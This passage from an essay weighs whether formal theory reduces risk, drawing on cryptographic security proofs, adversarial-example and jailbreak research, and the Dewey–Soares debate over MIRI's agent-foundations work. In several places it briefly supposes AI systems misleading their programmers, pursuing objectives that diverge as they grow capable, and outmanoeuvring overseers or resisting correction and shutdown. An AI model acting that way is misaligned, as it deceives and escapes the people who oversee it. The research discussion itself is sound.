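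The clearest example in their later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), is Bluetooth pairing, which lets two devices agree on a secret key. Each device picks a secret random number and uses it to compute a point on an elliptic curve, the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. The devices exchange points, and each combines the point it receives with its own secret number to get the key. To guard against someone intercepting the exchange, both devices then compute a six-digit code from the points and some random values, and the owner checks that the two screens show the same code.

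In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called "a rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

Real devices computed the code from the x-coordinates alone. An attacker in the middle could therefore leave x unchanged and set y to 0 in both directions, and the codes would still match. Multiplying such a point by an even secret number gives a degenerate result, which many implementations turn into a key of 0. Each device picks an even number half the time, so in a quarter of cases both end up with the key 0, which the attacker knows.

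Lindell's proof was for a slightly idealized version of the protocol in people's phones, in which the points were abstract elements of a group and had no coordinates. In that version the code depended on the whole point, so the attack would have produced different codes with probability 0.999999 and the owner would have noticed.

Koblitz and Menezes describe a similar history for the protocols that protect web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved a widely used design secure, but his model omitted the padding that real systems add to messages. Two years later other researchers used the padding to recover parts of messages. Engineers changed the protocol in 2006, and theorists proved a version of it secure in 2011. An attack in 2013 exploited small timing differences that the new model had also omitted. The 2018 version of the protocol dropped that method of encryption.

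They object to the word "proof", which suggests complete certainty to outsiders and may discourage them from looking further. They don't want cryptographers to give up proofs. A proof rules out whole classes of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others, and a step that is hard to prove may point to a real weakness.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), written before the Bluetooth proof existed, Oded Goldreich fiercely attacked their first article. He argued that rigour matters more in cryptography than anywhere else, because an adversary will look for the situation the designer didn't imagine, which makes intuition about normal conditions especially dangerous. He also said that schemes based on intuition had failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and proofs, but gave no figures.

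When a scheme that was proven secure fails, Goldreich blames the definition of security. Suppose we call encryption secure if nobody can work out the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets this definition. Someone could correctly prove this scheme secure, because the definition doesn't require the message to stay secret.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants less rigour, but it would not have protected Bluetooth users. The two sides agree that a theorem protects people only to the extent that its definitions match the real system and attacker. They disagree about whether theorists can be relied on to notice a mismatch, and the Bluetooth and web traffic cases suggest that attackers often notice first.

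Their other disagreement, which has developed since, is about a method used in many proofs. The method replaces a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, with an imaginary function whose outputs are perfectly random. Goldreich accepted this as a sanity check but said that it had become a "fetish" and should be abandoned. By his account, Koblitz and Menezes found it reassuring that the known counterexamples were contrived. He warned that attacks once considered contrived had later harmed real systems.

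*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on the Fiat–Shamir transform, a popular technique that other cryptographers had proved sound under this idealisation. Earlier counterexamples used protocols built to fail, whereas this attack breaks a standard, widely studied one. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, still considers the circumstances highly contrived and doubts that practical attacks will follow. Goldreich's warning looks more justified than it did in 2006, though nobody has shown harm to a deployed system.

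AI has made the outside check on cryptography even harsher. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. Each failure was one level above the assumption that the underlying problem is hard, so the system could be broken even if that assumption held. AI is also being used to attack the assumptions and basic algorithms themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. According to the newsletter BagheeraAltered, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December 2026 that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in mathematics underlying some current cryptography. The companies didn't name the algorithms.

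Checking the proofs themselves remains slow. Zhou (2026), in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, notes that a crash can reveal a software flaw, but an expert has to judge whether a supposed flaw in a security proof is real. Alignment theorems will need the same judgement, and far fewer people are trying to break them.

### Machine learning: attackers who make small changes

In 2013 researchers found that they could make a good image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. The discovery soon became a neat mathematical problem. An attacker receives an image x with correct label y and adds a change δ. Some mathematical measure of size, written ‖δ‖, must stay below a limit ε. Within that limit, the attacker picks the change that maximises the classifier's error L:

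δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Researchers score a defence by how often the classifier still gives the right label. The rules are simple and the score is a single number, so anyone can compare two defences.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who this attacker would be in practice. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used essentially these rules, and many cited security as the motive. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make a change that people couldn't detect, but found no compelling example.

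Papers on adversarial examples often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Neither takes any knowledge of machine learning, and car makers have to plan for missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream a boxing match alter the video to get past automatic filters, but they crop it or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. The papers also measured how much an image had changed in a way that poorly matched what people see. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet it usually counts as a large change by that measure.

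Three papers that tested other people's defences showed that 18 of them were weaker than reported, even by the field's own measure. A defence's score depends on how well its evaluators search for the most damaging change to the input, so a poor search makes the defence look stronger than it is. Gilmer and colleagues found papers reporting that a defence held up better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. That makes no sense, because the more powerful attacker can do everything the weaker one can.

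Researchers had a reasonable defence, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present as an opposing view in *Position*. They argued that everyone knew small changes were a simplified stand-in for real attacks, and that the problem was hard enough to drive progress. They also argued that solving it was necessary for real security, since an attacker who can do anything can also make small changes. Solving it is necessary if security means withstanding every possible attacker, but progress on small changes doesn't necessarily help stop other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues saw no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary stop signs less well.

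In the eight years since their critique, the field has moved on to large language models. Researchers now study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. Real people write these prompts, so the complaint about imaginary attackers no longer applies. But in a paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Rando and colleagues argue that the new work has more serious problems, because nobody has a formal definition of harmful output, the attacker can type anything, and companies change their models without announcing it. The older small-change problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

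They recommend going back to small, formal problems when the aim is scientific understanding. When the aim is to expose a real vulnerability, they think a loosely defined demonstration can be valuable, and they want every paper to state its aim. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also calls for simpler goals. It notes that independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences in the earlier period, and predicts fewer such checks for language models because attacking them takes far more resources. The attacks used as tests also need checking, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers often compare them in flawed ways.

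Rando and colleagues also argue that a field unable to solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving broad ones. That seems true when solving the broad problem requires solving the limited one. Otherwise, the argument can fail. For example, engineers can make a car that copes with missing and misread stop signs without solving the small-change problem. An alignment theorist who offers a simplified problem as a first step should therefore explain why a safe system would have to solve it.

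### Abstract theory that paid off

Defenders of abstract work can point to much better outcomes, some of them in the same fields.

David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method to decide whether any given statement of formal logic is provable. Alan Turing's 1936 paper, "On Computable Numbers", showed that none exists. To do this, Turing had to define exactly what a mechanical method is. He imagined a person calculating with pencil and paper and reduced the activity to a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. He then described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine whose rules are written on its tape. Finally, he proved that no mechanical method can answer certain questions about what these machines will do, and that none can solve Hilbert's problem either.

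Alonzo Church had reached the same negative answer slightly earlier, using a quite different definition. Turing showed that the two definitions cover the same calculations, and other proposals also turned out to be equivalent. Alex Altair and Elizabeth discuss this as a precedent for agent foundations, and it is probably the best one.

An electronic computer first ran a program stored in its own memory in 1948, and Turing's universal machine is an abstract version of the same idea. Turing designed a computer after the war, but historians still argue about how much his paper influenced the other pioneers. Konrad Zuse had built a working programmable machine in Germany by 1941 without relying on it. Computers would almost certainly have arrived without the theory, though people might have understood them less well.

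Claude Shannon's theory of information (1948) was closer to practical use because he worked at Bell Laboratories, among engineers who had to send signals down noisy lines. He proved that a channel of bandwidth B and signal-to-noise ratio S/N can carry at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second without error. Engineers could measure from the start how far below this limit they were, although the proof gave no practical method for reaching it and they came close only in the 1990s.

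Number theory went the longest without a practical use. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike use for it and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can read it. (*The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) notes that others had invented it earlier, in classified work.) In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a working version using a theorem that Leonhard Euler had published in 1763.

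Their system, RSA, starts from two secret primes, p and q. The owner publishes their product n and a number e, and keeps secret a number d for which ed leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). A sender encrypts the message m by dividing mᵉ by n and taking the remainder. The owner recovers m by raising that remainder to the power d, dividing by n and taking the remainder again. For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then n = 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 meet the condition. To encrypt the message 4, the sender divides 4³ = 64 by 33, which leaves 31. The owner then divides 31⁷ by 33, which leaves 4.

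Euler's theorem guarantees that decryption recovers the message, but keeping the message from an eavesdropper depends on how hard it is to find p and q from n, which nobody has proved to be hard. The old theory therefore supplied half of what the cryptographers needed. They had also started with a practical need and looked for mathematics to meet it. Koblitz, the critic of security proofs, did something similar in 1985, when he and Victor Miller independently proposed using elliptic curves in cryptography.

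### Why success stories give no base rate

People tell these stories only about abstract theories that eventually proved useful, so a funder can't infer from them that abstract theory usually proves useful.

Suppose historians know of 20 abstract theories that became enormously useful. If mathematicians produced 100 theories of comparable depth over the same period, the success rate was 20%. If they produced 20,000, it was 0.1%. The 20 examples show that a theory that looks useless at first can become useful, but not how often this happens. To estimate that rate, a funder also needs a count of the theories that led nowhere, and few people write histories of those.

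Tracing successful innovations back to the research behind them can give opposite answers about the value of that research. In the 1960s the US Defense Department did this for 20 weapons systems and found that science done without a practical aim had contributed almost nothing. The National Science Foundation then traced five other innovations, looking further back, and credited such science with about 70% of the key events. Neither study included research that had led to no innovation.

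A better method is to list work that looked promising before anyone knew how it would turn out, and then check what came of it. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this for medicine in 2003, using old journals. They found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 in which scientists reported a basic discovery and clearly promised a clinical use. About twenty years later, five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in wide use. These were laboratory findings with a stated application, so the figures are weak evidence about theorems. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for mathematical theories, so any success rate for alignment theory is a guess.

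Critics also select their examples. Naturalness and the small-change attacker are famous because they absorbed so much effort, and a random sample of elegant research programmes would include many that did modest good with little effort. For both reasons, the cases here are better for suggesting what to look for in a proposal than for estimating its chance of success.

### What separated the programmes

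The programmes that stalled were often as rigorous and as mathematically beautiful as the ones that succeeded. The clearest differences were in how the theory connected with things and people outside it. Lessons drawn from these differences are hypotheses at best, because they come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known. Some also depend on conditions that alignment researchers don't have.

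| Feature | Where it mattered | How far it carries over to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The symbols stand for things people can identify | Solow's "capital" and Turing's pencil-and-paper calculation did; the small-change attacker matched nobody Gilmer and colleagues could find | Almost fully. A reviewer can check it today, at least for systems that already exist |
| Outsiders can show that the theory is wrong | Attackers exposed the gap in the Bluetooth proof; string theory has had no decisive test | Partly. Current AI models can test some claims, but not claims about systems able to outmanoeuvre their overseers |
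| People working separately reach equivalent definitions | Church and Turing | Partly. Alignment theorists read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence |
| Someone with a practical need takes up the result | Engineers used Shannon's limit; Rivest, Shamir and Adleman used Euler's theorem | Partly. AI developers have the need, but a theorist has to give them something they can use |
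| The theory can wait | Two centuries passed between Euler's theorem and RSA | Hardly at all, if dangerous systems arrive within years |
| People can survive a failure and repair the design | Engineers repeatedly fixed the protocols for web traffic | Well for current models, but poorly for a system that people can't correct or switch off |

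## Writing out the path from a theorem to a reduced risk

The historical cases suggest what to look for in a proposal, but a funder also has to judge whether a particular theorem would make a catastrophe less likely. It helps to write down a theory of change, which lists the steps by which people expect an activity to produce its effect and the assumption behind each one. For a formal alignment project, this gives a chain of six claims, all of which must be true for the project to reduce the risk.

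### The six links

| Link | General claim | The claim for research on logical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| O | The obstacle is real | Developers can't make an advanced system's reasoning reliable without understanding how it should treat facts it has no time to deduce |
| C | The formal problem captures the obstacle | Rules for credences over logical sentences cover what matters about that reasoning |
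| S | Researchers solve the problem in time | Someone finds good rules before dangerous systems arrive |
| A | The solution applies to systems as people build them | The rules, or an approximation that keeps their good properties, fit real AI systems |
| U | Builders use it | Developers change a design, a test or a decision because of it |
| N | Other research would not have done the job anyway | No other method would have made the reasoning reliable enough |

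The probability that the work reduces the risk is the product

P(O) × P(C | O) × P(S | O, C) × P(A | O, C, S) × P(U | O, C, S, A) × P(N | O, C, S, A, U)

The bar means "given that", so P(C | O) is the probability that the formal problem captures the obstacle, given that the obstacle is real. It is easy to forget these conditions and count one doubt twice. For example, someone might doubt O because other methods seem to get around the obstacle, and then give N a low probability for the same reason.

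A grant changes only part of this product. If it raises the chance of a timely solution from 20% to 25%, and the other five factors multiply to 10%, it adds half a percentage point to the chance of reducing the risk. The 20% includes the chance that somebody else solves the same problem without the grant. MIRI tried to keep that chance low, saying in its 2016 fundraising appeal that it avoided problems that academic and industry researchers were well placed to address. Avoiding such problems makes a grant more likely to matter, but it doesn't support N, because a different method could still make the theorem unnecessary.

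Researchers sometimes complete one link and leave the others uncertain. In 2016 MIRI's researchers published logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public that October, Nate Soares, its executive director, called the result serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five big problems he had named a year earlier. He also said it wasn't a tool for aligning AI systems and wasn't terribly useful in isolation. The result turned S from a guess into something close to a fact for this problem, but it barely changed A and U.

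In the same session, MIRI argued that the leading AI teams would eagerly adopt alignment tools if an expert could easily see that they worked. This is a reasonable argument for U when the research produces a finished tool, but a much weaker one when it produces a clearer concept, because an engineer may not know how to use the concept.

### Dewey's estimate

The most careful public attempt to put numbers on such a path is by Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy. Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, began with MIRI's basic case as he understood it:

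1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people won't be able to intervene in many plausible systems once they are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need to understand deeply what they are doing, starting with such a description.

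This case mainly concerns problems nobody has foreseen. MIRI (2015) gave an example from circuit design, in which a search algorithm exploited the fact that circuit tracks can carry radio signals. If the engineers had tested its designs only in a simulation that left out radio, they would have missed the problem. MIRI concluded that people also need to understand how a search process works and why it should produce only satisfactory solutions.

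Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed cases, but he went back to the simple one because the others were less persuasive and didn't seem to capture MIRI's views. He agreed that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that highly reliable agent design would produce a description that could be used on real systems.

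He put the chance that it would apply to advanced AI at about 25%, with a question mark after the figure. The research aimed to produce sets of axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, and he had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. If the theory were going to apply to advanced systems, and those resembled the systems of 2017, some early results should already have been useful. Researchers also told him it would be extremely hard to relate current systems to such axioms.

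Even a correct theory might require too much computation to use directly. Engineers would then have to approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. The theory might also use the wrong concepts. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs can in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description may not help anyone understand how the network works or fails.

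Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look different from the machine learning of his day, and he didn't know how to get evidence about that. There is now some evidence against it. The leading systems are still large neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, says it expects the first truly dangerous systems to look roughly like current language models if artificial general intelligence comes soon. By Dewey's own reasoning, his estimate should now be lower than 25%.

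His second concern was that few AI researchers strongly supported the work. He relied most on Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and also on outside experts who had reviewed some of MIRI's papers in 2016. He considered whether MIRI's position outside academia and unusual writing style had put people off. He thought something like that had happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's decision theory, although he was fairly sure it was a significant advance. But a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the theory had convinced him it was good, and he had no comparable evidence for highly reliable agent design. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, so its style couldn't be the whole explanation.

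Because of these two concerns, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the research, if it became highly mature, would significantly help people build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible. He was assuming that people did relatively little other alignment research.

Dewey then dropped that assumption. He thought the most promising alternative was to train AI systems directly to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people would endorse individually. Dewey drew heavily on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that a system wouldn't need to copy human judgement perfectly, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed. If a lack of theory did cause trouble, Dewey thought some of it would probably show up in earlier,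 weaker systems, giving researchers a chance to notice that they needed the theory. He accepted that some failures would appear only in very capable systems.

He was about 75% confident, again adding a question mark, that other research of this kind was more promising. His credence that highly reliable agent design would be very helpful fell to about 10%, and he called this the figure relevant to decisions. One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise because it was more concrete, and that many of its problems would come up in MIRI's approach too.

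### Why his figures don't multiply

These percentages can't be multiplied together as if each were the chance of a separate step. The 75% was Dewey's confidence that other research is more promising, and a less promising approach can still help. If it were the chance that other research makes the theory unnecessary, 20% would fall to 5% instead of 10%. The lack of support among researchers isn't a separate step either, because Dewey treated it partly as evidence about whether the theory applies.

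He also raised his estimate because MIRI's researchers, whom he respected, were more optimistic, and he thought it would be a mistake to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. His 10% is conditional on the research reaching maturity, so it leaves out most of S. Someone who thought the research had a 30% chance of maturing in time would end up at 3%.

One dependence may strengthen MIRI's case. Dewey thought the theory was most likely to apply if advanced AI were unlike current machine learning. In that case, methods that fit current machine learning might also work less well, which would make N more likely given A than it is overall. Dewey expected learning from humans to apply to a broad range of systems, so he might have thought this correction was small.

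His figures are best read as he presented them, as a summary of his judgement after many conversations. He wrote that parts of the assessment were very likely mistaken, though he didn't know which.

He wanted to fund some of the work even at a credence of 10%, partly because other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect it. But it seemed less useful than other alignment research for bringing new people into the field, which he expected to be the main source of value from his current grants. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence about whether the theory applies, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

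### Soares's reply

Soares replied in the comments that he thought the basic case was a decent summary, but he disagreed that minor mistakes would probably lead to catastrophe. He expected that a system with a serious design flaw would most likely either not work at all or be so obviously misaligned that its developers wouldn't deploy it. He worried that a team might see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time because of an early design choice. He compared such a choice to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security vulnerabilities decades later.

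This makes O more believable, because O no longer requires small slips to be fatal. But it also needs the assumption that the stuck team, or a competitor, eventually goes ahead anyway.

Soares also put less emphasis on unforeseen problems. Dewey asked which foreseeable failures the research addressed, and pointed out that MIRI didn't seem to have chosen logical uncertainty with any particular failure in mind. Soares described several failures he thought were predictable. A system might look for extreme solutions, or have reasons to mislead its programmers. It might also pursue an objective that matches the intended one while the system is weak but diverges from it as the system grows more capable. He expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many such failures, without each open problem corresponding to a single failure.

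That is a fair answer to the criticism that MIRI had no idea what could go wrong. But it makes C hard to check, because if a theory is expected to help a little with everything, no single failure can show that it captured the wrong thing.

Soares largely accepted Dewey's account of the record on applicability. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, and he preferred Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents. Machine-learning researchers often use Bayesian probability to justify a method without implementing it exactly, and he hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in a similar way. This weaker kind of application is more likely than the kind Dewey had in mind, but each instance probably reduces the risk by less.

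Another disagreement about A concerned how easily basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, thought this was easier than Open Philanthropy's advisers believed, though he agreed with the reviewers that people would probably not have a principled understanding of early smarter-than-human systems by default. MIRI's fundraising appeal gave the same aim of inspiring AI research towards designs that are easier to align. On this view, a theory doesn't have to fit the systems people would otherwise have built, because it can lead them to build something else. That was unlikely to work in 2016, and it looks much less likely now that AI companies have invested so heavily in large neural networks.

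### Four arguments and the links they support

The four arguments that Rice and Manheim collected support different parts of the chain.

| Argument | Link it mainly supports | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility: the work adds some useful understanding | C, and a weak form of A | It may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion: alignment is hopeless while researchers are so confused about agents | O, and to some extent N | Other research also reduces confusion, and an imprecise theory may not help with real systems |
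| Precise specification: a theory will let people build at least one safe system from the ground up | A, for a system designed around the theory | Good reasoning may be too messy for a precise theory, or the theory may be too costly to use |
| Prediction: a theory will show roughly how any advanced system will behave | A, for systems of every kind | The same two objections, against a more demanding goal |

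Precise specification requires people to understand at least one advanced AI system well enough to predict how it will act, while prediction requires them to understand every advanced system that well. Precise specification is therefore much easier to achieve, but it makes U harder. A company can build a different system, so the theory protects people only if developers choose the one it describes. John Wentworth, who has criticised the field for working on easy problems, is working towards prediction and thinks this argument alone is enough to make the research a top priority.

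MIRI's staff most often justified their research as deconfusion. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that this argument has too many steps. A better theory of reasoning has to improve people's understanding of machine learning, and that understanding then has to make a far more advanced system safer. Shah thinks an imprecise theory can support one such step but not two, and he expects MIRI's theories to remain imprecise. His objection is weaker when the confusion is directly about AI safety, because only one step is then needed.

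None of these arguments gives a reason to expect success in time, and they provide little evidence about whether developers will use the results. Rice and Manheim's summary has the same gap. They treat the agenda as promising if AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the last three arguments works. Defenders of the agenda would have to argue for S and U separately. The condition about machine learning is also stricter than necessary, because a second approach can be worth funding even if the first has a good chance of succeeding. Rice and Manheim accept this when they report wide agreement that the field should pursue several approaches.

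### How far to trust the product

Small changes in the guesses change the answer a lot. If each of the six links has a probability of 60%, the product is about 5%. At 70% each it is about 12%, and at 80% about 26%. Few people can say whether they are 60% or 80% confident that a formal problem captures an obstacle, yet that uncertainty, repeated across six links, changes the result more than fivefold.

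The product also depends on how many links the path is divided into. If a sceptic splits each of the six links into two smaller claims and gives each claim a seemingly generous 80%, the product falls from 12% to about 7%, although nobody has learned anything about the project. People can therefore make almost any plan look hopeless by adding steps, or more promising by merging them.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Logical induction might help someone design a safer system or explain a failure in an existing one, or it might give a later theorist an idea they need. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

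The routes are rarely independent, though. All three might require the obstacle to be real and the theory to arrive in time. If those shared conditions have a 10% chance of holding, and each route then has a 50% chance of working, each route still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is only 0.1 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 9%, and adding more routes that depend on the same conditions can't raise it above 10%. Deconfusion, precise specification and prediction share most of their links, so having all three helps less than it would if they were independent. The product also leaves out any harm the work might do by advancing AI capabilities.

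For these reasons, the final number is a poor way to rank two projects unless the gap is very large. Writing out the chain is more useful for finding the weakest link. Evidence that raises a link's probability from 20% to 40% doubles the product, while raising one from 80% to 100% increases it by only a quarter. Dewey thought the weak link was A. He said that serious attempts to apply axiomatic descriptions to real systems were most likely to change his mind, so several more theorems from MIRI might have had little effect on his judgement.

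### Whether to work backward from the risk

All of this assumes that researchers can say in advance how their work might help. One way to make sure they can is to start from the harm and ask what would prevent it. Soares wrote in 2016 that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems by "backchaining from imagined disaster scenarios". Its researchers imagined trying to design an aligned system, perhaps with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they couldn't overcome even in principle. They had noticed, for example, that the best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle reasoning about themselves. Soares called this tugging on loose threads, and said that choosing a thread was very much a matter of mathematical intuition.

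MIRI was still working backward, but from a successful design instead of a particular disaster. In the question session a month later, Soares said that the ideal MIRI researcher has a view of the whole alignment problem that regularly affects their priorities, rather than just working on whatever looks interesting. The method makes sense because an obstacle that remains even with unlimited computing power must be a gap in understanding. Its weakness is that practical systems might never run into that obstacle. Soares replied that if a system's rules of thumb approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either. He also accepted that people more or less manage to trust their own reasoning without any such theory.

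Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes a more radical objection in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. DeepMind's team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It now recommends starting many projects from a theory of change and testing progress on proxy tasks, which can be measured today and should track the real goal. Ngo thinks this approach steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He makes what he calls a provocative version of the claim, that identifying a theory of change in advance is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. A commenter on an earlier essay, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*,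 made the same argument about Galileo and electricity.

The DeepMind team had partly conceded this, agreeing that undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries and that some of the field should do it. But it expected that too many people would already choose such work because it appeals to researchers, so it wanted the next researcher to do something more practical. It suggested that people exploring a new direction pause after about two weeks to review what they had found and decide whether to continue.

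Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious, engineering-style work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risk. Ngo said he didn't believe everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. But he thought engineering-style work helps only with some luck and can easily do harm, while agent foundations and interpretability were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Wei Dai, who had stopped working on decision theory because of its risks, questioned whether curiosity was so safe. He suggested that until recently it had been the main force behind AI progress, and so behind the danger.

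Ngo is right that a missing theory of change doesn't show that research is useless. But his examples are famous successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often research without a theory of change succeeds, and they don't show that useful theoretical work usually lacks one. Shannon and the inventors of RSA could have stated a theory of change. Newton and Darwin weren't seeking funding to prevent a particular catastrophe before a deadline.

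The best reply to Ngo is that his argument supports a way of funding research but doesn't support any particular project. If great discoveries are unpredictable, a funder has a reason to set aside part of its budget for curious and able people and let them choose their own questions. That policy has its own theory of change, which depends on how often such people find something useful and how long it takes. But the argument gives no reason to prefer one theorem to another, since it applies equally to every proposal whose author can't say how the work would help.

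Researchers who can't describe the whole path can still say what would make them stop. Soares had named his five open problems in advance, and in 2016 he said he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if it had failed to produce results of the calibre of logical induction within five years.

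## Turning a worry about AI into a mathematical problem

Link C, the claim that the formal problem captures the obstacle, is the hardest link to check by doing mathematics. It depends on formalisation, the step of replacing an informal concern with a precise mathematical problem. If that step goes wrong, all the later mathematics can be correct without addressing the original concern.

Suppose people worry that an AI system will deceive its operators, and a theorist turns this worry into the requirement that every sentence the system produces be true. Even if someone proves that a design meets this requirement, the system could still deceive people, because carefully selected true sentences can mislead. The difference between what a formal statement requires and what people wanted it to require is called the specification gap. A proof can't close this gap because it takes the formal statement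 as given.

A first attempt can be useful even if it misses part of the worry. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, is betting on precise definitions of safety. It expects definitions and designs to develop together, as they did in cryptography. Researchers may find the right concept through a new design, or learn from an impossibility result that they need to restate the problem. This works only if they check each revision against the original worry.

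### From a worry about reasoning to logical induction

MIRI's work on logical uncertainty is a good example because Soares publicly explained many of the choices behind it. The worry was that people don't understand how an advanced AI system would reason, so they can't tell when its reasoning will be reliable. MIRI's researchers narrowed this to how the system should treat claims when it has no time to work out whether they are true.

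They chose to represent those claims as sentences in formal logic. Soares's practical reason was that logic is the main tool mathematicians have for writing down claims such as "this program outputs 7", and that it comes with a large body of theory. He still thought practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic.

The next question was what good credences in such sentences would look like. Ordinary probability theory demands too much of a reasoner with limited time, so MIRI's researchers looked for two weaker properties:

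- Credences should respect known logical relations. If a reasoner knows that two claims can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1.
- Credences should respect patterns. Nobody has proved that all ten digits turn up equally often in π, but someone who has seen many of its digits should think a distant one is as likely to be a 5 as a 3.

Each property was fairly easy to get separately, but the simple methods didn't work together. Existing theory also failed in a way that would have been hard to guess from the original worry. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, includes infinitely many axioms about induction. One obvious way of applying Solomonoff induction to logical sentences treats these axioms as independent. If each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 and so on, which comes to zero, so a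 reasoner of this kind can't even suppose that they all hold.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published later in 2016, gives both properties with a single rule. In an imagined market, a ticket for a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's credence is the ticket's price. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay below a fixed amount while the possible gains grow without limit. The rule is that no trader can exploit the reasoner with a strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can satisfy this rule and that both properties follow from the rule.

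| Step | What it kept | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The system must judge claims it can't work out | The limit on time for deduction | Other reasons to distrust its reasoning, such as bad goals |
| The claims are sentences in logic | Uncertainty about mathematics and about what programs do | Learned systems. A neural network contains no obvious list of sentences with a probability beside each |
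| Credences should respect logic and patterns | Two things that competent reasoners do | How the reasoner gets from credences to actions |
| No fast trader can exploit the credences | Both properties, in the long run | Realistic computing costs, and any guarantee about a particular time |

The missing guarantee about time is probably the most serious gap, because people would have to live with the system while it was still wrong. Suppose a reasoner is 99% sure of various falsehoods every day for a trillion days, and then follows the rule perfectly. Traders can make only a finite profit from those trillion days, so the reasoner still meets the rule. One of the 2016 reviewers made a similar point about an earlier MIRI method.

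Soares defended MIRI's approach by saying that it started from ideal methods such as Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out, and worked towards practical ones. By that standard, even a method with a doubly exponential running time was progress, because a computer could in principle run it. This is a reasonable account of where to begin, but it doesn't show that anyone will get from there to a method with useful guarantees on a real machine.

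### Why theorists start with unlimited computing power

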